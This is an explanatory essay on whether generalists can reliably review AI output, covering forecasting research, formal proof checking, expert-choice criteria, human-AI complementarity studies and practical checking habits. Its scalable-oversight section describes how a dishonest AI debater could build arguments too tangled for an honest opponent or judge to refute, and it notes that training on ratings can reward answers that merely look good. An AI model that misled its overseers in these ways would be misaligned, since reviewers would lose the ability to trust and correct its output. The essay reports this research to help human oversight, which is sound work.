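The research most often cited in favour of broad thinkers is about forecasting. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported on 284 professionals who made tens of thousands of predictions about politics and economics over nearly two decades. He distinguished "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big theory, from "foxes", who draw on many ideas and change their views more readily. The foxes were more accurate, and the hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range forecasts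 within their own specialities, where they had the most material for defending their theory.

Tetlock also compared experts' forecasts within and outside their speciality, and found hardly any difference. Both groups did better than undergraduates who had read a short briefing. For these questions, a working knowledge of the subject seems to have helped, but deep knowledge added little more.

Tetlock's results don't show that generalists can review legal opinions or code as well as specialists can. Political events are so hard to predict that deep knowledge has little chance to help, and simple statistical rules outperformed even the foxes. In contrast, a missing clause or a wrong dose is an existing error that a knowledgeable person can often see. Being a fox also depends on how someone thinks rather than how many fields they know. A specialist such as a cardiologist is a fox if she considers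 several explanations and changes her mind, while a management consultant who applies the same framework to a wide range of clients is a hedgehog. Tetlock's results are therefore a reason to prefer open-minded reviewers, whether they are specialists or generalists.

### The closest thing to a direct test

No published experiment appears to have directly compared generalists with specialists as reviewers of AI output containing known errors, counting caught errors and false alarms separately. The data-science experiment by Wiles and colleagues comes closest. It compared 487 consultants, who were generalists, with 44 data scientists from the same firm, who did the same tasks without AI. Each consultant had 90 minutes for each of two tasks, chosen at random from three. Half of the consultants could use ChatGPT, and the others received training in ordinary web resources.

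In one task, which was partly a review, consultants went through possible AI outputs for a model that predicted whether a couple would take out a mortgage, checked the statistical recommendations, and answered questions about problems such as poor performance. The other tasks were writing code to clean two datasets and building a model to predict football results. The table shows how many percentage points the consultants fell below the data scientists.

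| Task | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT | With ChatGPT and coding experience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checking and interpreting statistics | 32 | 12 | 5 |
| Writing code to clean data | 63 | 14 | 5 |
| Building a predictive model | 43 | 26 | 20 |

These figures are encouraging for generalists, particularly because the researchers designed the tasks so that ChatGPT's unaided answers would be wrong. Consultants who did well must have steered or corrected it. But the 32-point gap suggests that their general ability was of limited use for checking statistics without help, and ChatGPT did not close the gap completely. The data scientists might also have scored higher if they had been allowed to use it.

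The score for the statistics task combines checking with interpretation and general knowledge of machine learning, so it doesn't measure the share of errors that consultants caught. Two consultants could have earned the same score even if one spotted most of the errors but misread the model's results and the other did the reverse.

Familiarity with the result may explain some of the success in coding. In the firm's own account of the experiment, *GenAI Doesn't Just Increase Productivity. It Expands Capabilities*, Sack, Krayer and colleagues (2024) point out that most consultants already cleaned data with other software. These consultants couldn't write Python, but they knew what clean data should look like, so they were closer to the task than their lack of coding experience implies.

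People with coding experience got better results even on tasks that required no code. Sack and colleagues suggest that this is because they are in the habit of breaking a problem into parts they can check separately. If so, a generalist could use the same skill in different fields. But people who can code have often studied some statistics too, so they would already be closer to data science. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it didn't assign coding experience at random.

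Consultants who did the work with ChatGPT didn't become specialists either. When they were tested afterwards without it, they answered technical questions no better than those who hadn't used it. They had spent only a few hours on the tasks and didn't know that a test was coming. Deliberate study may work better. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026), people who taught themselves a technical field with a language model performed significantly better on average than those who used traditional resources. But their better performance doesn't necessarily mean they could recognise a model's mistakes in that field.

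A proper test would give the same AI outputs to specialists in the field, to generalists, and to specialists from another field who are as unfamiliar with the subject as the generalists. Comparing the last two groups would show whether breadth itself helps. The outputs would need several kinds of planted errors, since generalists might catch a badly framed question but miss an omission like the one in the trading software. Some reviewers should also be able to consult a specialist, because knowing when to ask is supposed to be one of generalists' main strengths.

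Until someone tests this directly, the evidence favours choosing generalists whose experience is close to the work and giving them a specialist to consult. Sack and colleagues recommend both this access and regular checkpoints for reviewing output, because an overconfident generalist may not know when to ask for help. The checkpoints take place whether or not the generalist suspects a problem. If a specialist also examines a random sample of the outputs the generalist has accepted, the organisation can find out which errors the generalist misses.

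## Can a reviewer check work they could not have produced?

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Someone who could never solve a hard sudoku can check a finished one in a minute, and some results in research mathematics are also easier to check than to find. If all AI output were like this, a reviewer would need far less expertise than the person whose work the AI took over.

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the AI model Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. Each map has a Jacobian determinant, which measures how much it stretches space around each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first.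 The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, gives a map for which this fails:

$$F(x,y,z) = \begin{pmatrix} (1+xy)^3 z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy) \\ y + 3x(1+xy)^2 z + 3xy^2(4+3xy) \\ 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z \end{pmatrix}$$

Its determinant is −2 everywhere. But it sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to the point (−1/4, 0, 0), so nothing can undo it, because you can't tell from the result which point it came from. Checking where the two points go takes school arithmetic. For example, the last coordinate of the result for the second point is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Checking the determinant takes some university calculus or a few seconds of computer algebra.

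Tao calls the verification "extremely quick" but thinks brute force would have been very unlikely to find the map, since more than a thousand coefficients have to cancel at once. His post gives the number as 1,299, but the formula beside it works out to 1,329, an error that a reader with a calculator can find even if they could not have written the post. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed the result with separate proof software in an entry dated the day of the announcement.

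Doing the calculation is much safer than asking an AI system. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook (2026) asked Claude whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture before the counterexample was found. Claude replied that nobody had found one.

The counterexample is easy to check because it comes with a certificate, the computer science term for evidence that anyone can test by following a fixed routine. Claims that something exists often have short certificates, but a reviewer who approves an open-ended analysis is claiming that nothing is missing, and that kind of claim usually has no short certificate.

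Suppose a hospital manager asks an AI system why more patients are being readmitted, and gets a twelve-page report attributing this to early discharge. The manager can check every figure against the hospital's records, find them all correct, and still miss an explanation the report omits. For example, the hospital might have changed its definition of a readmission halfway through the year. To discover that, the manager has to think of other explanations and look for data on them, which is most of the work of doing the analysis. A good-looking result can also be mistaken for proof that the analysis is sound. In the data-science sessions that Ma and colleagues observed, models that had merely learned their own labelling rule scored above 90%.

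A lot of mathematics can't be checked quickly either. Anthropic describes how Claude found a new result while working on the Riemann zeta function, a central object in number theory, for a user who mostly sent messages such as "keep going". Claude had copies of itself review the proofs, look for counterexamples and prove the result from scratch. It then recommended that a human number theorist validate the work, and two of Anthropic's mathematicians examined it. By this account, the user who commissioned the result left the checking to others.

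### What a proof checker leaves to the reviewer

Proof checkers make certificates available for much more of this work. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. Someone first has to write the proof in a formal language such as Lean, which used to take experts years for a large proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude did this in 11 days for the theorem that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Mathematicians needed months to verify Andrew Wiles's original 129-page proof. Claude's proof is 13 million lines of Lean, but nobody needs to read them all. The reviewer reads the statement being proved and the definitions it uses, and confirms that the statement is Fermat's claim.

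That is manageable for a theorem that fits on one line. Software is harder, because somebody has to decide what the program should do and write this as a formal specification. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs are valuable, but a secure program can still calculate the wrong answer. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), a blog post for a verification company, points out that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. It argues that as proofs become easier to produce, specification and modelling become the bottleneck.

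*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. Someone wants a program that returns the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result is not negative. A program that always returns 0 meets that specification, so the checker rightly accepts the proof, even though the program returns 0 instead of 7 for the list 5, 3, 7.

Vempaty and colleagues also reran an existing method for generating verified programs, using Claude Opus 4.7. On one set of simple tasks, the checker accepted 99.1% of the programs, but only 1.9% of the accepted ones had a proof tied to a separately defined specification. Almost 95% stated no condition that the result had to meet. The researchers stress that the other proofs aren't all empty. A sensible condition written directly into the program also fails their test, and the method they reran was designed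 to check expected results by running the program. Still, it would be a serious mistake to read "99.1% verified" as "99.1% correct". Even in the researchers' own system, which requires proofs to be tied to a separate specification, between 11% and 15% of verified programs failed hidden tests.

Specialists also get specifications wrong. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) had AI agents work through CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming problems with formal specifications written by people. The specification was arguably wrong in 80 of them, and another 13 problems had more than one reasonable reading. CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every finding. Automated testing by another group had flagged only 18 specifications.

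Reading a specification can be a substantial job. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that a full cryptographic protocol can require people to audit a thousand lines of Lean. The reviewers had to know both the protocol and Lean, but they found this much easier than checking every argument in the original paper by hand, particularly with the English theorems beside the Lean versions.

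A proof checker therefore saves the reviewer the considerable work of judging the argument, but someone who knows the field still has to judge whether the statement being proved is the right one. Even with a flawless proof that it followed the published standard, the trading system described earlier would still have rejected the messages that firms actually send.

### How laypeople choose between experts

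Most AI output comes with no proof, so a reviewer who can't judge the content has to judge the source. The philosopher Alvin Goldman examined this problem in a 2001 paper, *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, about a layperson choosing between two experts who disagree. Goldman identified five kinds of evidence the layperson might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people qualified to assess the experts, evidence of the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

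A layperson often can't follow an expert's argument, but when two experts disagree, they may notice that one answers every objection while the other dodges. Goldman treated this as indirect evidence of expertise, but knew that it could just reflect skill in debating. The persuasive but wrong recommendations in Dell'Acqua and colleagues' experiment suggest that the risk of mistaking persuasiveness for expertise is greater with AI systems.

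Agreement is worth little if the people who agree aren't independent. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, so that a thousand followers add nothing to the guru's own word. Asking a second AI model is better than that, but not by as much as one might hope. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on about 3,200 questions. Sonnet was wrong on 33% of them and Gemini on 35%. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong on about 12%, but both were wrong on 25%. Groups of three laypeople were slightly less accurate than Sonnet, yet they and Sonnet were both wrong on only 21%. For these questions, ordinary people gave a more useful second opinion on Sonnet than another AI model did. (The researchers chose sets of questions that a model found difficult,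 which may exaggerate how often two models fail together.)

A benchmark score is the closest thing an AI system has to a diploma. Because AI ability is so uneven, a high score on medical exam questions is weaker evidence that a system can do the work on a ward than a medical degree is that a doctor can. The benchmark itself may also be faulty. Before the audit of CLEVER, a low score on that benchmark was as much evidence of faults in its specifications as of weakness in the models.

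An AI system isn't paid for its opinion, but its developer wants satisfied customers. Developers also train models partly on people's ratings, which can reward answers that look good without being good. A layperson who suspects that a surgeon is too keen on surgery can ask a physician who doesn't operate, but it is harder to find a model whose training didn't reward pleasing people.

Track records are the most promising of the five. Goldman pointed out that someone who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether the eclipse arrives on the predicted day. An organisation can test an AI system on a thousand old cases with known outcomes, which is more than any human expert would agree to. The test requires outcomes that a layperson can recognise, cases that weren't in the system's training data, and new work that resembles the old. The organisation also has to repeat it when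 the developer updates the model. Some work, such as a legal opinion that no court ever tests, may have no outcome to score.

There is a more basic difference from Goldman's problem. A reviewer normally has one AI output and no second expert to dispute it.

### Using AI to judge AI

Scalable oversight refers to methods that use AI to help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In *Supervising unreliable experts*, yondonfu points out that organisations already do something similar with people, through peer review and through red teaming, in which one group attacks another's work. The essay adds that supervisors need to pick up "good enough" knowledge of the field along the way.

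Debate, the best-known method, has two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a less knowledgeable judge decides between them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018. They hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie, because a debater needs to point out only one flaw and the judge needs to check only that flaw. If so, debate would reduce an analysis that nobody can check as a whole to a few claims that a person can check.

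Researchers typically use questions with known answers, so they can tell whether the judge was right, and give the judge less knowledge or information than the AI. Samuel Bowman and colleagues did this in 2022 with an ordinary chatbot. Julian Michael and colleagues tested debates between people in 2023, and in 2024 Akbir Khan and Zachary Kenton led separate experiments on debates between AI models. Also in 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to criticise computer code.

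| Experiment | Who judged | What they could see | Results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bowman and colleagues | Non-specialists | Specialist exam questions, or questions about a story too long to read in the time, plus an unreliable chatbot | More accurate than the chatbot alone, by about 10 points, and than people alone |
| Michael and colleagues | People who could not read the story in question | Arguments and quotations from two human debaters, or from one adviser | 84% right with debate, 74% with one adviser |
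| Khan and colleagues | People and weaker AI models, neither of whom could read the story | Arguments and quotations from two AI debaters | People 88% right, AI judges 76%; 60% and 48% without help |
| Kenton and colleagues | Weaker AI models only | Arguments from stronger models about reading, mathematics, code and other subjects | Debate beat a single adviser; against no adviser, it helped clearly only when judges lacked the text |
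| McAleese and colleagues | Paid programmers | AI-written code with critiques from people or CriticGPT | Preferred CriticGPT's critiques for 63% of naturally occurring errors |

In most of the debate experiments, the single adviser had to defend a wrong answer half the time. A real AI adviser is right more often than that, so the comparison makes having a single adviser look worse than it would be in practice. The models are also several generations old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

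For generalists, it matters more that the judges in the reading experiments lacked only information. They hadn't seen the story, but once a debater produced the right quotation, they could understand it as well as anybody. A layperson reviewing a tax opinion, by contrast, could read the whole tax code and still not know which clause matters or what it means. Kenton and colleagues' mixed results outside the reading tasks suggest that debate is better at supplying missing information than missing understanding. Shi and colleagues interpret the research on debate in much the same way.

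Debate also faces a theoretical objection. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described how a dishonest debater could build an argument so long and tangled that the honest debater knows it is wrong but can't find the mistake. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a form of debate intended to prevent this. They proved that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win without much more computing power than its opponent. The proof covers idealised debaters and doesn't show how a tired reviewer would judge the transcript.

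McAleese and colleagues found that people working with CriticGPT caught more bugs than people working alone, but no more than CriticGPT alone. These teams did report fewer imaginary bugs than the model, which is worth having if each false alarm takes a programmer an hour to check. Shi and colleagues' summary, that CriticGPT could not lift the human-AI team above the model alone, is therefore true of the number of bugs caught but not of false alarms.

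The CLEVER audit is a more recent example of AI criticism that worked. The researchers asked the agents to support their claims that specifications were wrong with arguments or counterexamples. An input on which a specification gives the wrong answer is a certificate, much like the two points in the Jacobian case. But the people who accepted the findings had written the benchmark, so the audit is evidence that AI can help specialists check their work, but little evidence that it can help anyone else.

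### How much could people and AI gain from each other?

Complementarity means that people and AI do better together than either does alone, which is possible only if they err on different cases. Shi and colleagues measured this on 3,957 questions like those that overseers of AI face. The questions covered whether a household robot should refuse a dangerous request, whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive, and which factual statements were true. Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people recruited online. For each question, three people answered unaided, three with one kind of AI help and three with another. They took the most common answer in each group of three as the human answer.

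The unaided groups were right on 62.5% of the questions and Sonnet on 65.3%. These totals break down as follows.

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

If somebody always knew which of the two to believe, the combined accuracy would be

$$P(\text{AI right}) + P(\text{people right, AI wrong}) = 65.3\% + 12.7\% = 78.0\%.$$

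Combining the two can improve on the more accurate partner by at most 12.7 percentage points, the share of questions that only the less accurate partner gets right (the smaller of the two disagreement cells). Accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to who should check an AI system, because a rather inaccurate reviewer can be useful if their errors fall on different questions from the system's, while an equally accurate reviewer who fails on the same questions adds nothing.

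The 78.0% is a ceiling, because reaching it requires knowing which answer is right. Any practical rule for choosing between the answers will gain some of the 12.7% and lose some of the 15.5%. For example, taking the human answer on a random half of the questions would gain about 6.4 points and lose about 7.8, leaving accuracy at 63.9%, below Sonnet alone.

Shi and colleagues tested rules based on confidence across 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure, statistical adjustment and human-AI pairing. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, the average was 0.3 points below the better single source. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 73% of the time. For agreement among the three people, the figure was 64%, compared with 50% by chance. The AI gave no sign of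 doubt on many of the errors that people could have corrected. On unsafe household tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer five times out of five in 39 cases that people had judged correctly.

Choosing by confidence can work on narrower tasks. In a 2025 fact-checking study by Rishub Jain and colleagues, combining human and AI ratings according to the AI's confidence beat using either alone. Results from the larger suite suggest that such a rule doesn't work reliably across different kinds of questions.

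Some of the differences between people and AI may also reflect how strict each was rather than what each could detect. On clearly specified household tasks, people were readier to refuse. They correctly refused 48 unsafe requests that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. But people also wrongly refused 15 safe requests that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet wrongly refused only one that people accepted. On reports about insider trading, Sonnet was stricter. It wrongly called 31 honest messages deceptive that people judged correctly, and caught four deceptive ones that people missed. An organisation could get part of the benefit of human review by adjusting the AI's threshold instead.

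### When assistance makes people err with the AI

Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of help. Sonnet offered up to three possible answers with short reasons, in random order and without marking a preferred one. Gemini divided the question into smaller parts, filled in those where its confidence was high and left the rest to the person. Overall accuracy changed little, from 62.5% to 61.7% with Sonnet's help and to 64.5% with Gemini's.

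Those averages combine large losses on some questions with gains on others. On the questions that Sonnet got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% unaided to 20.6% with its help. On those that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On questions that the models got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 points with Sonnet and 11.5 points with Gemini.

Sonnet was wrong on about 1,370 questions. Unaided people would have corrected about 500 of these errors and assisted people about 280. With assistance, the share of questions on which people are right and Sonnet is wrong falls from 12.7% to about 7.1%, so by the formula above, the ceiling for the pair drops from 78.0% to about 72.4%. A manager who looked only at the reviewers' own accuracy would see a fall of less than one point.

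In one question, people had to pick the better of two chatbot replies about the harmful effects of music. Both made the same four points, but one ended by asking whether these resembled a film the user had watched. All three people without AI help chose that reply, as the original user had. All three who saw Sonnet's notes, which described the film question as "out of place without prior context", chose the other reply. So did all three who had help from Gemini, which had already filled in that the film reference was irrelevant. Unlike the original user, the raters hadn't seen the earlier conversation, so this is more an example of AI influence than of a clear mistake.

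Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational. They ran the three conditions as separate studies and can't establish that people were assigned at random, so the assisted groups may have differed from the unaided ones in other ways. All the unaided answers on the household tasks came from just 11 people. Each kind of help also came from a different model, so the effect of the method can't be separated from the effect of the model. On two of the eight question sets, the assistants couldn't search the web, but the comparison models could. Accuracy on one of these sets fell by 26.3 points with Sonnet's help, and the weaker assistant may be part of the reason.

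The data were also fragile, as the researchers report. On one set of questions, their software had discarded 25.8% of the unaided answers because of how people typed them, but almost none of the answers given with Gemini's help. Until the researchers fixed this error, it accounted for most of the apparent benefit of Gemini's help on those questions.

Even so, a fall of about 15 points with both models is hard to dismiss, and it fits the earlier experiments in which wrong advice displaced right answers. One would also expect a fall when the help consists mainly of answers. On one set of questions, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts it was supposed to share with people. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but the list included a correct one, people choosing from the list rarely picked it (11% of the time on the deception questions).

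Breaking a question into parts can also fail when the parts omit something important. In a related 2026 study, Yuzheng Xu and colleagues found that this method helped people with factual questions and reading comprehension but not with spotting deception. According to Shi and colleagues, the parts covered what a conversation was about but not whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. A reviewer could answer every part correctly without considering that.

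## Which skills help a reviewer catch unreliable output?

Before chatbots existed, fact-checkers, auditors and software testers had worked out most of the useful practices for catching errors, so much of the evidence is about human work. Some of these practices need almost no subject knowledge, but others fail without it.

### Forming an expectation before reading

Before opening the output, the reviewer writes down roughly what answer they expect, or at least the points any good answer has to cover. This is one of the few ways to catch omissions.

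Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people to plan events such as a staff retreat. Participants could see a plan written by ChatGPT, from which the researchers had removed a key step. People who requested the plan or leaned on it wrote more detailed answers, but they didn't check it thoroughly and missed the key information. They had a reason to be careful, since the most complete plan for each event won $10. (People who felt less sure of their own planning were more likely to ask for advice, so some of them might have forgotten the step anyway.)

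Someone who had listed the steps first could have compared the plan with their list, though the experiment did not test this. The evidence on committing to an answer first is mixed. Doing so made no overall difference for physicians judging heart sounds in a study by Schlicker and colleagues. But Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that people relied less on wrong advice if they had to decide first, ask for the advice or wait for it.

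Anyone can adopt the habit in any field, but an outsider's list will omit whatever the outsider doesn't know. The programmer with the trading software would never have written "handles each firm's private dialect". A generalist can partly make up for this by borrowing from a professional checklist or a good example of earlier work.

### Splitting the work into checkable parts

A long report is hard to judge as a whole, so the reviewer breaks it into figures, claims and steps that they can check separately. Suppose that a report makes 20 independent claims, each 98% likely to be right. The chance that at least one is wrong is

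$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 33\%.$$

A reader can therefore find every claim believable, with good reason, and should still expect an error in one report out of three.

In a fact-checking experiment in Gaole He's dissertation, *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), some people judged a complicated statement as a whole with AI advice, and others worked through the smaller facts it depended on. Splitting the task helped when the AI's advice was misleading, but it was not better in general. The parts can also leave out what matters most, as the research on spotting deception showed. The reviewer also has to ask whether the conclusion would follow if every part were true.

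Few reviewers have time to check 20 claims equally well. A generalist can usually identify the important claims by asking which ones would change the decision if they were false. Subject knowledge helps more with judging which claims are likely to be false.

### Comparing each claim with its evidence

A reviewer can catch unsupported claims by opening the cited source, or the data behind a chart, and checking whether it supports the sentence. Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang had people check citations from four AI search engines this way in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023). Citations fully supported only about half of the sentences, and about a quarter of the citations didn't support the sentence they accompanied. Those systems and rates are long out of date, but a reviewer still can't tell from the presence of a citation whether it supports the claim.

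Checking a claim against independent evidence is probably the most useful practice for generalists, because it often takes only patience. It would have exposed the mismatch between code and text that all 20 reviewers in Ma and colleagues' study missed. The model's explanation of its own answer does not count as independent evidence, because the model produced both.

A match shows only that the report represents its source faithfully. The source may still be wrong or concern a different situation. In a technical field, a layperson may also misread the source in the same way the model did.

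### Leaving the page

In *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), the education researchers Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched ten historians, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge unfamiliar websites. In one task, participants compared an article from the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main US professional body for children's doctors, with one from the American College of Pediatricians, a much smaller group that broke away over adoption by same-sex couples.

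Every fact-checker judged the Academy's site more reliable. Historians often thought both were reliable, and most students preferred the College's. The historians and students tended to stay on a page and study its layout, logo and references, all of which the organisation controls. The fact-checkers soon left the page, opened new tabs and looked up what others said about the organisation. Wineburg and McGrew call this lateral reading.

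The groups were small, and fact-checkers do this for a living. Still, the result is encouraging for generalists, because fact-checkers with a simple habit and no special knowledge of medicine did better than historians, who are experts in weighing sources.

Schools have since tried teaching lateral reading. In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (2022), Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues followed 499 high-school students in one district, where ordinary teachers gave some classes six 50-minute lessons. These classes became better at judging online sources than matched classes without the lessons. Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues reported similar gains among college students in 2021. Both trials used web material, so they don't establish that the same lessons would help people review AI output.

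A chatbot's answer has no publisher to look up, so the reviewer has to search for the claim itself or investigate each source the answer cites. Asking the same chatbot again is not really an independent check, and asking another model is only partly one, because two models often make the same mistake. Lateral reading works in any field where independent people have written about the matter. It is little use for a company's private sales data, or for a question so specialised that nobody else has discussed it.

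### Rough estimates and edge cases

A reviewer can catch some wrong numbers by working out roughly how large they should be. If a report puts a town's annual spending on school meals at £90 million and the town has 6,000 pupils, that is £15,000 per pupil, which can't be right.

In *Improving Comprehension of Numbers in the News* (2016), Pablo Barrio, Daniel Goldstein and Jake Hofman added short comparisons to figures from news articles, for example by turning a total into an amount per person. In experiments with more than 3,200 people, the comparisons made readers substantially better at noticing figures that the researchers had altered. A reviewer, however, has to think of such comparisons without help.

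Reviewers can check rules and formulas in a similar way with edge cases, by trying an extreme input and seeing whether the result still makes sense. Suppose an AI system proposes a bonus formula that divides each employee's sales by the number of complaints about them. The formula looks sensible, but it fails for an employee with no complaints because it divides by zero. Software testers have used edge cases for decades, but there seems to be little experimental evidence on how much they help people who review AI output.

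Both methods work across fields as long as everyday knowledge narrows down the answer. With either one, a reviewer who knows roughly what a pill weighs can catch a drug dose that is a thousand times too high, but a dose that is double the correct amount will look fine to anyone but a specialist.

### Knowing how current models fail

The most useful thing for a reviewer to know about current models may be that a confident answer is weak evidence of a right one. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that most leading models rarely decline to answer. On realistic factual questions, a model's measured confidence is higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 70% to 85% of the time. That is well above chance, but too low to filter out errors without losing many right answers. In the paper's example, withholding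 enough doubtful answers to cut a model's error rate from 25% to 5% also discards more than half of the right ones.

Knowledge of specific AI failures goes out of date. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) opens with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, miscounting the letter R in "strawberry". A reviewer who still tests AI systems by having them count letters will learn little about how current agents fail. The same paper describes a problem that matters more for agents. They have to decide when to act, check their results or ask for help, and their confidence can mislead them in each of these decisions.

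There is some evidence that knowing where a model is likely to be weak helps reviewers. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) cites an experiment in which a short lesson explained that a model may do worse on some kinds of data than on others. People who took the lesson relied less on the model for cases unlike its training data. The lesson gave them an idea of where to look for mistakes, which a general warning that AI can be wrong does not.

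### The practices applied to one report

Suppose a charity's finance director, who has no medical training, reviews an AI-written report that recommends paying for cancer screening. The report contains two errors. It gives the cost of screening 40,000 people at £50 each as £200,000. It also concludes that screening saves lives because 90% of patients whose cancer was found by screening were alive five years later, compared with 60% of other patients.

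| What she does | Cost | Conclusion that screening saves lives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lists in advance what the report must cover | Ticks off "cost" | Sees the survival rates and ticks off "lives saved" |
| Splits the report into parts | One multiplication | Two survival rates and a conclusion |
| Compares claims with their evidence | The price and the number of people match the supplier's quote | Both rates match the cited study |
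| Leaves the page | Other suppliers charge about the same | The journal is reputable and the researchers don't sell the test |
| Makes a rough estimate | 40,000 × £50 is £2 million, so the total is wrong | Both rates look plausible |
| Allows for how models fail | Ignores the confident tone | Ignores the confident tone, but finds nothing to object to |

She catches the wrong cost but misses the unsupported conclusion that screening saves lives. The higher survival rate may come entirely from finding cancers earlier. For example, a patient who will die of the cancer at 70 regardless of treatment survives three years after diagnosis if symptoms reveal it at 67. If screening reveals it at 64, the patient survives six years and counts as a five-year survivor, without living any longer. To show that screening saves lives, the report would have to compare death rates between people who were offered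 screening and similar people who weren't.

Considering an edge case would have exposed the problem. The reviewer could have asked what would happen to the survival rates if treatment did nothing, and worked out that they might still rise. This reasoning takes no medical training, but she would have had to think of the question. Specialists in screening ask it routinely and call the effect lead-time bias.

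A physician might not have helped her. In *Do Physicians Understand Cancer Screening Statistics?* (2012), Odette Wegwarth and colleagues surveyed 412 American primary care physicians and found that about three-quarters took a better survival rate as proof that screening saves lives. The charity needs somebody who understands screening statistics, and a medical degree doesn't reliably show that.

### Knowing the limits of one's own judgement

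These practices take time, so people mostly use them when they have doubts. The other skills therefore depend on metacognition, the ability to judge one's own knowledge and decisions.

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues had 246 people answer 20 reasoning questions from the American law school admission test with help from ChatGPT. On average, participants got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7, so their own contribution slightly lowered the score. Participants were a little more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones (82 against 77 on a 100-point scale), but for 36 of them, confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

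A second experiment included a group without AI and promised a bonus for accurate self-assessment. Its results don't support the conclusion that AI makes people overconfident.

| | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers out of 20 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Own estimate | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |

Both groups overrated themselves by nearly the same amount, though perhaps for different reasons. In the first experiment, people thought that ChatGPT alone would have got 17.7 right, four more than it did, and that they would have got 11.6 without it. Much of their error therefore seems to have come from overrating the AI. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) gives a related reason for such misjudgements. A novice using AI can produce work that looks like an expert's, so the quality of that work is a poor guide to the novice's own competence.

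People who knew more about AI weren't better at judging their own performance. Those who claimed more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores slightly more (a correlation of 0.21). They rated their own knowledge, so some of them may have been confident people in general.

About a fifth of participants said they had worked out their own answers first and used ChatGPT only to check them. The paper gives their average score as 10.5, compared with 13.0 for people who mostly copied ChatGPT's answers. The 10.5 figure is doubtful, so it is not a strong reason to advise against forming an expectation first. The group averages combine to 12.5, but the overall average was 13.0. If the other groups' averages are right, the people who checked must have averaged about 12.7.

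In Colombatto and colleagues' second experiment, which assigned AI advice at random, seeing a plan also raised people's confidence in both the AI and their own planning.

#### Overconfidence and reliance

In one study, He and colleagues tested whether people who overrate themselves ignore advice, as one might expect. The 249 participants answered reasoning questions, saw advice from an AI system that was right two-thirds of the time, and could then change their answers. After six questions, they estimated how many they had got right. The table uses the two reliance ratios introduced earlier: how often people corrected a wrong answer after right advice, and how often they kept a right answer despite wrong advice.

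| Own estimate | Final answers right | Switched when they disagreed with the AI | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Too low | 72% | 50% | 65% | 67% |
| Accurate | 61% | 53% | 58% | 41% |
| Too high | 45% | 32% | 27% | 27% |

People who overrated themselves switched less often, which He and colleagues describe as under-reliance. But these people were also poor at holding on to right answers when the advice was wrong, so they weren't just stubborn. (Each person saw only about two pieces of wrong advice, so the self-reliance figures are rough.)

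Part of this pattern comes from the method. He and colleagues grouped people by comparing their estimated scores with their actual scores on the same six questions. Somebody who got only one question right could hardly underestimate their score, so low scorers were likely to be classed as overconfident whatever caused their low scores.

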